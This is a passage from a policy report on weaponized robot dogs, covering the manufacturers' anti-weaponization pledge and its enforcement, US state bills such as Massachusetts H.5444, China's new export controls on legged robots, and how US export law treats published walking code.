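The companies also promise to review customers' intended uses "when possible", wording that Military Times singled out as a reason for scepticism. Some limit is reasonable, since Unitree can't question a person who buys a Go2 from a shop. But each company decides for itself when a review is possible, and nobody outside the company checks that decision.

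In another passage, the signatories say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Fortune took this to mean that the companies accept armed robots as long as private citizens and businesses don't have them. But the passage covers only technologies that governments already use, and it doesn't release a signatory from its own promise. Under a literal reading of the letter, Boston Dynamics can't arm a Spot, even for the US Army.

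Finally, the companies promise to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk, but don't commit to installing any. The letter provides for no deadline, auditor or penalty. The signatories admit that their commitment isn't enough by itself and ask lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

### How a maker can enforce a ban

A manufacturer has five main ways to act against a customer who arms a robot.

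| Means | What the maker must know | What a reseller's customer or second-hand buyer can avoid | Does replacement walking software defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales screening | Who the buyer is and what he really intends | All of it, if the maker never deals with him | No, because the check comes before the sale |
| Contract terms | Who broke them, with enough proof for a court | Often all of it, if he never agreed to them | No, because they ban the weapon whatever the software |
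| Refusal of service | Which robot carried the weapon | Some of it, if he can get parts and repairs elsewhere | No, because a broken leg still needs repair |
| Remote disabling | Which robot to disable, and how to reach it | Nothing automatically, because the mechanism stays in the robot | Possibly, depending on where the mechanism is |
| Limits on low-level access | Which customers have paid for access | The limit itself, if the robot is already unlocked | No, because the limit keeps such software off the robot |

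Screening works best when customers are honest about their plans. In 2020 Boston Dynamics refused to let someone use Spot in a haunted house because it didn't want people to associate the robot with fear, according to an Associated Press interview quoted by FAD Magazine (2020). The next year the art collective MSCHF put a paintball gun on a Spot and let people control it over the internet. Boston Dynamics was furious and said MSCHF had misled it about its plans.

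Boston Dynamics' current contract, dated December 2025, forbids customers to use Spot as a weapon, to "enable any weapon" with it, or to deliberately hurt or frighten people or animals. The ban makes no exception for police or armies. In most disputes neither side can claim indirect or punitive damages from the other, but a customer who breaks this ban loses that protection. American police forces must publish a policy on their use of Spot before the first delivery, and it should cover weapons.

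Someone who buys a Spot second-hand may never have agreed to these terms. The software licence isn't transferable, so the buyer might have no right to run the robot's software, but Boston Dynamics would have to find them before it could enforce the licence.

Boston Dynamics can also punish a customer without going to court. In the 2020 interview, Michael Perry, a vice president, said the company could void the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the robot's licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot. Under the current terms, the licence ends as soon as a customer uses Spot as a weapon, and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions.

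In practice, the company can't act until it learns that a robot has been armed. The contract allows it to use the robot's performance data for support and product improvement, but doesn't mention using the data to look for weapons. Weapons would be hard to detect that way anyway, since a rifle weighs no more than many ordinary payloads. The company is more likely to learn of an armed Spot from a video, which may not show whose robot it is.

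Public walking code might help an owner escape only one of the sanctions, remote disabling. A robot with a different controller might keep walking if the shutdown depends on the stock controller, but changing the controller makes no difference if the shutdown is built into a deeper layer, such as the motor electronics. The contract doesn't specify which applies to Spot.

Limiting low-level access prevents most robots from running downloaded policies, but it does little to stop people from arming them, because a robot can carry a gun while running its stock controller. Boston Dynamics' warning to customers who buy joint-level access to Spot is about unexpected movements, not weapons.

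### The record since 2022

Unitree robots have carried weapons in China's drill with Cambodia, in the US Marines' Go1 exercise and probably in Haiti. The letter binds the companies that signed it, not their customers, so the Haiti footage doesn't prove Alvy's claim that nobody listened to the letter. In August 2025 Unitree said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications, ThreatBeat reported. No public evidence contradicts this. If that account is true, the armed robots don't by themselves put Unitree in breach of its promise.

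Unitree's record on reviewing customers is much worse. In August 2024, nearly two years after the letter, a manager named Huang told Sky News (2024) that Unitree couldn't control what buyers did with its robots and that it was "thinking about how to prohibit military use in the future", which suggests that it had no effective ban at the time. Under Unitree's disclaimer for its robot dogs, users promise to be "responsible for their own actions and all consequences".

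A May 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) lists Beihang University and North University of China, both known for weapons research, among Unitree's customers. The letter also mentions sales to Chinese police for surveillance, which the pledge doesn't prohibit. North University is the more serious case. Kharon found that it stated a weapons-related purpose for a purchase only two months after the pledge. If the university ordered directly from Unitree, even a basic review should have caught this. If it used a reseller, Unitree may never have seen the stated purpose, because a promise to review customers covers little when other companies handle the sales.

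Unitree is not publicly known to have cut off a buyer for arming a robot. Cutting off the Chinese army would be difficult because Unitree depends heavily on state support.

Boston Dynamics maintains its ban on arming its robots, but says it is committed to partnerships with police and military agencies, for jobs such as inspecting unexploded bombs. *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, a post on Open Robotics' own forum, calls this hypocritical. It quotes an Army text about a project that put a sensor kit on four Spots for an infantry programme, and concludes that Boston Dynamics and Open Robotics support weaponization because their technology has both civilian and military uses. The Army text shows that a signatory's robots can help soldiers fight without carrying weapons themselves, which the letter does nothing to prevent. It describes sensors and no guns, so it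 isn't evidence that Boston Dynamics broke the pledge.

ANYbotics still had the letter on its website in July 2026. Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics don't appear to have withdrawn their signatures, but there is little public evidence of how they apply the pledge.

No army is known to have mounted a gun on Boston Dynamics' Spot. The company's policy may be part of the reason, but armies have had little need to challenge it because they can buy an armed robot dog from Ghost Robotics.

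### Why Ghost Robotics didn't sign

In *Robots in the Real World*, Ghost Robotics "applauds the spirit" of the letter but objects that the signatories never define "general purpose". The company calls the pledge ambiguous and doubts that it works. Ghost Robotics has an obvious interest in criticizing the pledge, but it is right about the missing definition.

The company also told Daily Dot that it doesn't make payloads and doesn't dictate to government customers how they use its robots. The argument for this position is that governments, not manufacturers, should decide how a country's soldiers are armed, because democratic governments, unlike robot companies, answer to courts and voters. The argument is weaker for exports, because the manufacturer can choose which governments to sell to.

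The distinction between robot and payload also understates Ghost Robotics' involvement. In 2021, Ghost Robotics displayed a Vision 60 carrying a rifle made by another company and advertised the rifle's range.

Signing would have been expensive for Ghost Robotics, which depends on military and government customers and develops products with them. Roaten reports in *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV* that the company built a robotic arm after the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force said they wanted one for breaching doors and bomb disposal. The company could have signed the pledge and still offered the arm, which isn't a weapon, but it couldn't have knowingly supported the special operations trials with rifles.

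### The Massachusetts bill

The signatories asked for laws, and Boston Dynamics says it worked on the Massachusetts bill with two legislators, Lindsay Sabadosa and Michael Moore, and with civil rights advocates and other robotics companies. In July 2025 it testified for the bill with MassRobotics, a local robotics organisation, and a trade association for makers of unmanned vehicles, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) also covers the industry's support.

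The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate an armed robot. It would cover people who aren't bound by a sales contract, because it would apply whether the robot was bought new, second-hand or through a reseller, and whatever walking software it runs. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody, and a fourth 10 to 15 years in state prison. Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue.

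The bill defines a weapon as a device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person". That covers pepper spray and rubber bullets as well as guns. The law firm Mintz says companies elsewhere in the country already sell robots with flamethrowers. A seller might argue that a flamethrower is designed to burn brush, so a court might have to decide whether the ban applies.

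The bill would also make it a crime to use a robot, armed or unarmed, to threaten to commit a crime, or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone.

The bill would place no obligations on companies that sell unarmed robots. Boston Dynamics would not have to screen its customers or give its robots a means of being disabled, and publishing a walking policy would not be an offence. This makes the bill easy for manufacturers to support, though it also puts the blame on the person who adds the weapon, which seems fair.

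The Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard are exempt, as are defence companies for work under a Pentagon contract. The state's attorney general could grant waivers to others for education, entertainment or research into how to prevent weaponization.

The exemption for police is narrower than the law firm Mintz suggests in its summary, which mentions bomb disposal and emergencies with an imminent threat. The text lets police use an armed robot in such an emergency only for "the destruction of property". They could blow open a door to reach a hostage, but the exemption doesn't cover using the robot to kill the hostage-taker, as police in Dallas did to a sniper in 2016. A third police exemption, for testing and training, mistakenly refers to itself when the drafters evidently meant the other two.

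Police would have to report every use of a robot that is armed or carries a disrupter (a tool for disabling bombs), and get a warrant wherever an officer would need one. These duties wouldn't apply to robot dogs that carry only a camera, which is how American police normally use them.

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 20 May 2026. Athol Daily News (2026) described the vote as "nearly unanimous", and LegiScan's *MA H5444* gives it as 155–1 in one place and 154–1 in another. The next day the bill went to the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means, which already had a similar bill from Moore, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (Massachusetts Legislature). The formal session ended on 31 July, and in September LegiScan's *Legislative Research* still listed the May referral as the last action.

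The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last full week of November, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). Massachusetts can still pass bills in informal sessions, but a single objection can block one. If this bill doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to start again, as they did when its predecessor, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024), did not pass despite a committee's recommendation.

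### Other states and the dispute over police

California came closer in 2024, when both chambers of its legislature unanimously passed Assembly Bill 2681, Mintz notes. The only penalty was a fine of $100 to $2,000, and the bill exempted the Pentagon, its contractors, academic research and film props that fire blanks, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024), he supported a ban on weaponizing robots but objected that police sometimes use them to deliver "less-lethal force", for example to drive an armed man out of a building.

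Newsom had a point, because tear gas from a robot may be safer for everyone than sending in officers. But he could have asked for an exemption limited to such weapons. Private Californians can still arm a robot without breaking this law, although ordinary gun and assault laws apply.

New York has two competing approaches. The New York State Assembly's *NYS Assemblyman Clyde Vanel and Senator Jeremy Cooney Introduce NYS Responsible Robotics* presents a bill that, like the one in Massachusetts, would ban armed robots but allow police to use them to save lives. BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025) shows the current version still in committee in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) instead targets police use, as does a New York City proposal described in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026).

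| Proposal | Police | Armed forces | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | May use armed robots on explosives and, in emergencies, on property | Exempt | Passed the House in May 2026, then went to a Senate committee |
| California AB 2681 | Too restricted, in the governor's view | Exempt | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York S3133 | May use them to save lives | Exempt | In committee in January 2026 |
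| New York S3049 | Main target of the bill | Not the subject | Sent to committee in January 2025 |
| New York City Introduction 871 | May not use or threaten to use armed robots | Not the subject | Introduced in April 2026, in committee |
| Montana | Barred, like everyone else | Not stated | Not passed by March 2025 |
| Rhode Island | May not acquire robot dogs or drones, armed or unarmed | Not the subject | Not passed by March 2025 |

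Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes the Montana and Rhode Island proposals. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation on 30 November 2026 that Americans still had no laws protecting them from armed police robots. That is slightly overstated, because California's AB 481 requires local approval before police can use one. But requiring approval is a weaker protection than a ban, and San Francisco's board briefly gave that approval.

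The bills that manufacturers favour would mostly affect hobbyists, criminals and companies that sell armed robots to the public. They wouldn't have stopped the Marines, whom the Massachusetts bill exempts, or the Chinese and Salvadoran armies, which no American state can regulate.

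## Export controls on legged robots and the exemption for published code

The state bills would punish people who arm a robot, while export controls apply earlier, when goods, software or know-how leave a country. On 30 November 2026 China announced export controls specifically for legged robots. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for the more capable robot dogs, for some joints, and for a wide range of software and technology. American rules have no comparable entry for legged robots, and they do not cover software that anyone may download.

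### What China controls

Xinhua's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) gives the full text of the notice, which the Ministry of Commerce issued with the customs administration. A robot needs a licence if it reaches any one of these thresholds:

| Property | Legged robot | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
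| Stable operation in heat or cold | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | The same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | The same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Longest jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Highest climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

One- and two-legged robots are exempt unless they can join together into a controlled machine, so finished humanoids are mostly free to leave.

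A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specially for a controlled robot and it exceeds both 200 newton metres (Nm) of torque and 100 Nm per kilogram. The strongest joint of Unitree's Go1 produces about 36 Nm.

The software entry has no performance threshold. It lists robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to cloud computers, and systems for collecting data and training models. A separate entry lists ten kinds of technology, including motion control, navigation, dexterous hands and the coordination of robot groups. Both entries apply to items specially designed for "all types" of legged robots. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) and *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (TechNode, 2026) both interpret this as software for any type, though a company could argue that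 it means only software that works on every type. Under the broader interpretation, exporting the software for training a humanoid from China may require a licence even when exporting the humanoid does not.

For all end-use conditions, the notice refers exporters to China's Export Control Law of 2020 and the regulations on dual-use items. Under these rules, exporters must document who will use the item and for what, and the foreign user must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without permission. Exporters also need a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that it could endanger China's national security or help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

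Customs officers will check robots that fall just short of the thresholds for export control. An exporter must declare such a robot as uncontrolled and list its specifications, and customs can hold the shipment if it doubts them.

### A Go2, a B2 and a training repository

Unitree's industrial B2 is the easy case, because any one of four capabilities would be enough to bring it under the controls. The company advertises a top speed above 6 m/s (21.6 km/h), a range of about 20 km without a load, a jump of 1.6 m and the ability to climb 40 cm obstacles. 吕 (2026), in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*, also considers the B2 likely to be controlled, but notes that this depends on its configuration and the authorities' decision. The B2 weighs about 60 kg, so it exceeds the 80 kg weight limit only if officials add its 40 kg payload.

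The small Go2 probably falls outside the export controls. It weighs about 15 kg, and its listed top speeds run from 12.6 to 18 km/h. Unitree advertises a climbing height of about 16 cm. Its range is closer to the limit, since walking at 1 m/s for the four hours Unitree claims for its largest battery would cover 14.4 km. The Go2's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth are radio links in the ordinary sense, but the Chinese term, 电台, usually means a military or amateur radio set. If Wi-Fi counted, nearly every robot dog would need a licence and the other thresholds would be pointless.

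Jumping is harder to judge, because how far a robot jumps depends heavily on its software. In *Robot Parkour Learning* (2023), Zhuang, Fu and colleagues trained policies that let two small Unitree robots, the A1 and the Go1, climb 40 cm obstacles and leap 60 cm gaps. Either feat would reach the Chinese limits for a legged robot, and the team released its code. Officials will presumably judge a robot by what it can do as sold. If so, a foreign buyer could import an uncontrolled robot with low-level access and load a policy that takes it past the limits. Public walking code would therefore weaken the restriction, though the buyer still wouldn't get the B2's payload or range.

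A public training repository is the most uncertain case. Unitree's unitree_rl_gym, which contains learning code and simulated robots, appears to be a model training system and perhaps also a simulator. A finished policy is harder to classify because the software list doesn't mention locomotion controllers, but "motion and task control technology" might cover it.

The notice exempts motion control technology used for basic research, which helps a Chinese university that wants to publish a new control method. The training software comes under a different entry, which has no research exemption. The notice also doesn't exempt material that is already public. Chinese law counts it as an export when a Chinese person or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, so uploading one to GitHub, where foreigners can download it, could well qualify.

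There are also arguments that the controls don't cover published code. A "system" may mean a commercial platform rather than a folder of scripts. The licensing procedure also assumes a named end user, and someone uploading public code can't name one. A general exclusion elsewhere in Chinese law might apply as well, although the notice doesn't point to one. In *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*, 易 (2026) expects companies that share development platforms and license software abroad to need more careful legal checks.

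The controls can't undo the release of what Unitree has already published, because people outside China have copies. They also don't apply to legged_gym or Isaac Lab merely because Chinese engineers use them. Developers outside China wrote both, and Isaac Lab supports robot arms as well as legged robots. The first practical sign of the controls' effect will be whether Unitree keeps updating its repositories after 29 December.

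### Security, retaliation or bargaining

The ministry's stated reason for the controls is military use. In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson mentioned reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and cited national security and China's duty to prevent the spread of weapons. China gave advance notice to governments with which it holds regular export control talks, and it promised to approve applications that meet the rules.

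Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told 万 (2026), in *部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制？*, that robot dogs can carry explosives and guns, and that large numbers of cheap ones could carry out complex attacks. He said the thresholds were meant to cover robots with military potential but not ordinary ones. Rui Ma, a China technology analyst, similarly said in Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) that China wants to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries.

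Several thresholds fit that aim, because range, extreme temperatures and satellite links matter more to an army than to a laboratory. None of the thresholds measures whether a robot can carry a rifle. A licensing officer could now question exports like the robots that looked like B2s at the Emirati–Azerbaijani exercise. But if the Salvadoran robots in Haiti are Go2s, the hardware rule would probably have allowed their export.

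Mills (2026) writes in *Legged Robot Exports Restricted by China in New Controls* that many people see China's controls as a response to the American limits on new foreign robots in July, but names nobody who does. Better evidence comes from China's commerce ministry, which promised at the time to "resolutely retaliate" if the ban went ahead, according to *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026).

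However, China had already retaliated by November. On 5 August it tightened controls on exports of drone-related items to the United States, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities (2026). *准入式贸易管控*, a note from the law firm Han Kun (蒋, 熊 and 叶, 2026), also describes a series of countermeasures that month. The robot controls apply to every country and fall first on Chinese exporters, so they look less like pure retaliation than the August drone controls, which named the United States.

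Bargaining could be a motive alongside the others. A licence requirement lets the government speed up or delay shipments as relations change, without announcing a new rule. China used its rare earth controls this way in 2025, when it suspended their expansion after a deal with the United States. The spokesperson's offer of talks is consistent with a bargaining motive, but governments commonly make such offers.

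The technology list suggests that China also wants to protect its industrial lead. The list includes dexterous hands and human–robot interaction, which have little to do with scouting or bomb disposal but matter a great deal to companies that want to build humanoids. Companies can export finished humanoids from China, but they may need a licence to export the know-how for making them. Gao also mentioned China's leading position when he explained the timing.

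### What the licences will cost

Unitree's shares fell 8% on 1 December, and the company said it was still assessing the effect. Its overseas sales were 732 million yuan in 2025, about 44% of the total, but most of that money did not come from controlled robot dogs. Humanoids earned more than robot dogs that year, and small models make up much of the robot dog business. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs will bring in about 10% of Unitree's revenue in 2026. That figure includes sales within China, so the licences affect a smaller share.

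As 易 points out, companies that focus on industrial customers have more to lose. AgiQuad delivers 40% of its robots abroad, and nearly 70% of its shipments go to industrial customers. Deep Robotics sold 681 of its X-series robots in 2025 at an average of 287,500 yuan (about $40,000), and these sales made up more than half its revenue. Its overseas sales had just grown about sixfold.

The licence is free. The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide, though some special reviews don't count towards that limit. A power company that orders a B2 for inspections can probably plan around the delay. It may worry more about spare parts and technical support, since a robot with a broken leg can't be used while a new joint awaits approval. Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, told Mills that the added bureaucracy would hurt Chinese developers even if the ministry approved most applications.

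Boston Dynamics or ANYbotics could therefore gain some foreign customers. But their robots cost much more than Go2s, and laboratories that buy Go2s probably won't notice the rule.

### Where a robot dog fits in American law

In the United States, export controls on dual-use items fall under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and those on weapons and other military equipment fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Each set of regulations has its own list, and an exporter has to find the entry that describes the product.

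Three Commerce entries mention robots:

| Entry | What it covers | Ordinary robot dog? |
|---|---|---|
| 2B007 | Robots designed for explosive munitions environments, heavy radiation or altitudes above 30,000 m | No |
| 2B207 | Robots designed to handle high explosives or withstand radiation, controlled for nuclear reasons | No |
| 2B997 | Other robots that use sensor feedback in real time to generate or change their programs | Possibly |

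The EAR define a "robot" as a manipulation mechanism that can position materials, parts or tools, so the last entry may not cover every walking robot, although it sounds like a description of one. The drafters evidently had factory arms in mind. A Spot with an arm fits this definition much better than one that only carries a camera. A robot dog that fits no entry falls into a residual class, EAR99, which covers most consumer goods.

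Whether a robot is classified as 2B997 or EAR99 matters little for most sales. Commerce controls 2B997 only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters need a licence for few destinations, and EAR99 goods can go almost anywhere unless the buyer or the use is restricted. A German factory can therefore expect a Spot from Massachusetts to arrive without an export licence, while a B2 from Hangzhou will need one. An accessory can be harder to export than the robot, since some thermal cameras are strictly controlled under their own entries.

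The EAR apply to a Go2 that someone ships from Texas to Mexico, because the robot is in the United States when it leaves. They generally don't apply to a Go2 that goes straight from China to El Salvador, unless it contains enough controlled American parts or depends on American technology in ways the regulations list.

In 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should control exports of several emerging technologies, including tiny robots, swarms and robots that assemble themselves. It does not appear to have added an entry for legged locomotion since then.

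### How a weapon changes the class

A legged robot can fall under much stricter export controls if it is designed for military use or carries a gun. Commerce Department entry 0A606 covers unmanned ground vehicles specially designed for military use. The State Department's munitions list covers ground vehicles that are armed or specially designed as platforms to deliver munitions. Nobody has published a ruling on whether a four-legged robot counts as a "ground vehicle", but the term isn't limited to vehicles with wheels or tracks, and officials would have strong reason to include a robot that carries a grenade launcher.

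The Commerce Department could therefore control exports of a Vision 60 with a camera, while the State Department would most likely control exports of the same robot with an integrated rifle. CODiAQ was built around its weapons, so it almost certainly belongs on the munitions list, and the foreign ally that asked to evaluate it would need American approval. The State Department requires licences for nearly all destinations and normally refuses arms exports to China. Removing the gun before shipment wouldn't necessarily take a robot off the munitions list if its maker designed it as a weapons platform.

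The gun also has its own export classification. The Commerce Department controls exports of most semi-automatic rifles, but fully automatic rifles and firearms designed to include automatic tracking or firing remain on the munitions list.

Software can change class in the same way. A private controller tuned to absorb the recoil of a particular armed robot would probably count as ITAR technical data, although an ordinary walking policy would not. The ITAR also control "defense services", which include helping a foreigner to develop or modify a weapon. The State Department has long held that such help can need approval even if the helper uses only public information. An American engineer who is free to post a walking policy publicly may therefore still need approval to fit it to a foreign army's armed robot.

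### Military buyers and the Entity List

The military end-use rule restricts exports of otherwise uncontrolled items to military users, or for military purposes, in certain countries. It applies when the exporter knows, or the government has told him, that an item is meant for such a user or purpose. The rule covers everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but only listed items for China, including various electronics, computers and sensors. An American company that wanted to sell a robot dog to the Chinese army would have to check the robot, its parts and the buyer.

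The Entity List is simpler, because it names particular companies and institutions. An exporter needs a licence to send them some or all items under the EAR, and Commerce often refuses. Unitree does not appear to be on it, but it is on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. According to humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*, the Pentagon designation keeps Unitree out of Defense Department contracts. It doesn't by itself stop an American company from selling Unitree a chip, and Nvidia had announced a research partnership with Unitree shortly before the American import ban.

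If Commerce added Unitree to the Entity List, the listing would restrict what American companies could send it, such as onboard computers. It would not stop Americans from buying a Go2 or Unitree from using public code. Beihang University, one of Unitree's customers, has been on the list for more than twenty years, and its students can still legally download a walking policy published by an American laboratory.

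### Why published code falls outside

Public code stays available because of how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "published" in 15 CFR 734.7. Unclassified software or technology counts as published once someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. Published software is not subject to the EAR, so its export classification, destination and buyer do not matter.

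Take an MIT student who has trained a policy for the Go1:

1. **While the policy is private,** the EAR apply. It is probably EAR99, so the student can email it to a colleague in Germany without a licence, but not to a university on the Entity List.
2. **Once it is on GitHub under an open licence,** the EAR no longer apply to it, and anyone may download it, including the listed university.
3. **If the student then writes a private version for that university,** the EAR apply again to the new code, even though most of it came from the public version.

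Whether code counts as published depends on whether recipients may distribute it further, not on its price or purpose. Code under a BSD or MIT licence clearly qualifies, and code under a licence that allows sharing but forbids military use arguably does too. Code isn't published if a laboratory approves each applicant and forbids them to pass it on. Oddly, careful researchers who screen users this way bring their code under export law, which they could avoid by releasing it to everyone.

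A neighbouring section of the EAR keeps unpublished university research outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy or security restrictions. Military funding doesn't remove this protection, so researchers funded by DARPA and the Air Force could release walking code. Restrictions in the contract can remove it. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of arms export offences after he shared data from an Air Force drone project with foreign graduate students and took some to China.

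The exemption exists partly because a licence cannot control who receives a file that everyone can download. It also protects scientific exchange. Its drawback is that it covers all published code, however harmful, unless a special exception applies.

### Gun files and encryption

Congress and the Commerce Department can make exceptions, and the clearest one concerns firearms. In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed put files for a 3D-printed pistol online. The State Department told it to take them down, which began years of lawsuits. Commerce took over most ordinary firearms in 2020 and wrote an exception into section 734.7. A file stays under the EAR, even after publication, if all of the following are true:

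- Someone has posted it on the internet in an electronic format.
- It is ready to go into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment.
- The equipment would use it to make a controlled firearm, or the frame or receiver that forms its core.

The exception is narrow and doesn't cover printed books about gunsmithing or general-purpose design programs. Several states sued because they thought the new rule was too weak, but in 2021 a federal appeals court held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing the transfer to Commerce.

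A trained walking policy resembles a gun file in that a user can run it without understanding it. Training code is less like one, since the user still has to produce the policy. Unlike a gun file, though, a walking policy doesn't produce a weapon, and most of the robots it could run on need no licence. A rule that followed the firearms precedent closely would cover ready-to-run software for aiming or firing a robot's gun, but not the walking policy.

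The current rules for encryption are a milder model. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Today developers can publish most encryption source code freely, but if the code uses non-standard cryptography, they have to send the government a copy or the internet address. Commerce could ask for similar notice of walking policies without having to approve each release. Officials would then know which policies had been published, but the notice wouldn't stop anyone from using them.

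### The 2025 rule on AI model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful AI models, those trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations. The rule exempted weights that developers had already published, known as open weights, and closed models less capable than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

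A walking policy would not have come close to the threshold. Processing one training sample takes very roughly six operations for each adjustable number in the network. The University of Louisville's Go1 policy has about 190,000 such numbers, and the legged_gym run on rough terrain went through 147 million samples five times. A network of that size trained on that many samples needs about

$$6 \times 190{,}000 \times 147{,}000{,}000 \times 5 \approx 8 \times 10^{14}$$

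operations. That is about a hundred billion times below the limit. The critic network and the simulated physics add to the total, but not nearly enough to matter. Compute is a sensible proxy for the power of a large language model and a useless one for a locomotion controller, so a control on walking policies would need a different test.

Such a test might use thresholds like China's for speed, jumps and climbs, which officials can measure. But a control policy's top speed depends on the robot, the surface and the load, so the regulator would have to specify all three. A user could also retrain the policy the day after the test.

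The rule on weights is a weak precedent because it never took full effect. It does show that American officials who wanted to control trained networks chose to leave published ones out rather than write an exception like the one for gun files.

### The free-speech objection

An American rule against publishing walking code would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence requirement for encryption code. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the government couldn't require him to get permission before publishing it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

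Courts have let the government regulate what code does, even when the code is protected as speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it. Courts in such cases ask whether the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricts much more speech than necessary. In the dispute over the pistol files, an appeals court declined in 2016 to suspend the government's restrictions while the case went on, but it didn't decide whether they were constitutional.

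For walking software, the source code of a training pipeline has the strongest claim to protection, because engineers read it, criticise it and learn from it. The trained weights, a file of 190,000 numbers, have a weaker claim because nobody can read an argument in them, though researchers publish weights so that others can check their results. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on model weights.

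The government would have an important interest in keeping armed robots from hostile armies, but it would have difficulty showing that the rule served that interest. A judge could ask how a ban on downloads would stop someone whose robot already came with a working controller, and the government would find no good answer in the known cases of armed robot dogs. A narrow rule on ready-to-run software for weapons would be much easier to defend than one covering everything that helps a robot walk.

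### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Much of the American list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Members include the United States, Switzerland, South Korea and Russia, but not China. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and each government writes and enforces its own law.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list has a robot entry that closely matches entry 2B007 in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so it doesn't cover ordinary robot dogs either. General notes to the list exclude software and technology "in the public domain", which the arrangement defines much as the EAR define "published". Code under a BSD licence qualifies, because copyright doesn't take software out of the public domain in this sense. ETH Zurich could therefore release legged_gym from Switzerland under much the same exemption as MIT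 used to release its controllers from Massachusetts.

A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement may control more than the list requires, as the United States did with gun files. Changing the list itself requires the agreement of every member, including Russia, so a new entry for walking software is unlikely soon. Some members have avoided the need for unanimity by adopting matching national controls on quantum computers and chip-making tools. They could do the same for locomotion controllers, but they would have to give up the public-domain exclusion for code that has already been copied around the world.

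## The American ban on new foreign-made robot dogs

On 28 July 2026, four months before China announced its export licences, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots. Nearly every product that emits radio waves, including any robot with Wi-Fi, needs FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell it, so the decision closed the American market to new foreign-made robot dogs.

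The ban is meant to reduce spying, sabotage and dependence on foreign suppliers. It doesn't distinguish between armed and unarmed robots or restrict walking software.

### The two stated risks

The FCC maintains a "Covered List" of equipment that it is barred from authorising because of a risk to national security. It can't add to the list on its own initiative. On 27 July, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent it a formal finding, called a national security determination, and the FCC had to act on it.

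The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the two risks in the determination. A supply chain vulnerability could disrupt the American economy and national security, and someone could hack networked robots to spy on Americans, gather intelligence or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the evidence included a flaw found in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. Researchers have also found security flaws in Unitree's robots that could let outsiders control them or see what they record.

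The Covered List used to consist of named companies such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has added whole categories of foreign products, starting with drones and then routers. The robot entry applies to every foreign country, so it affects Switzerland's ANYbotics as well as China's Unitree. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says China is widely understood to be the target.

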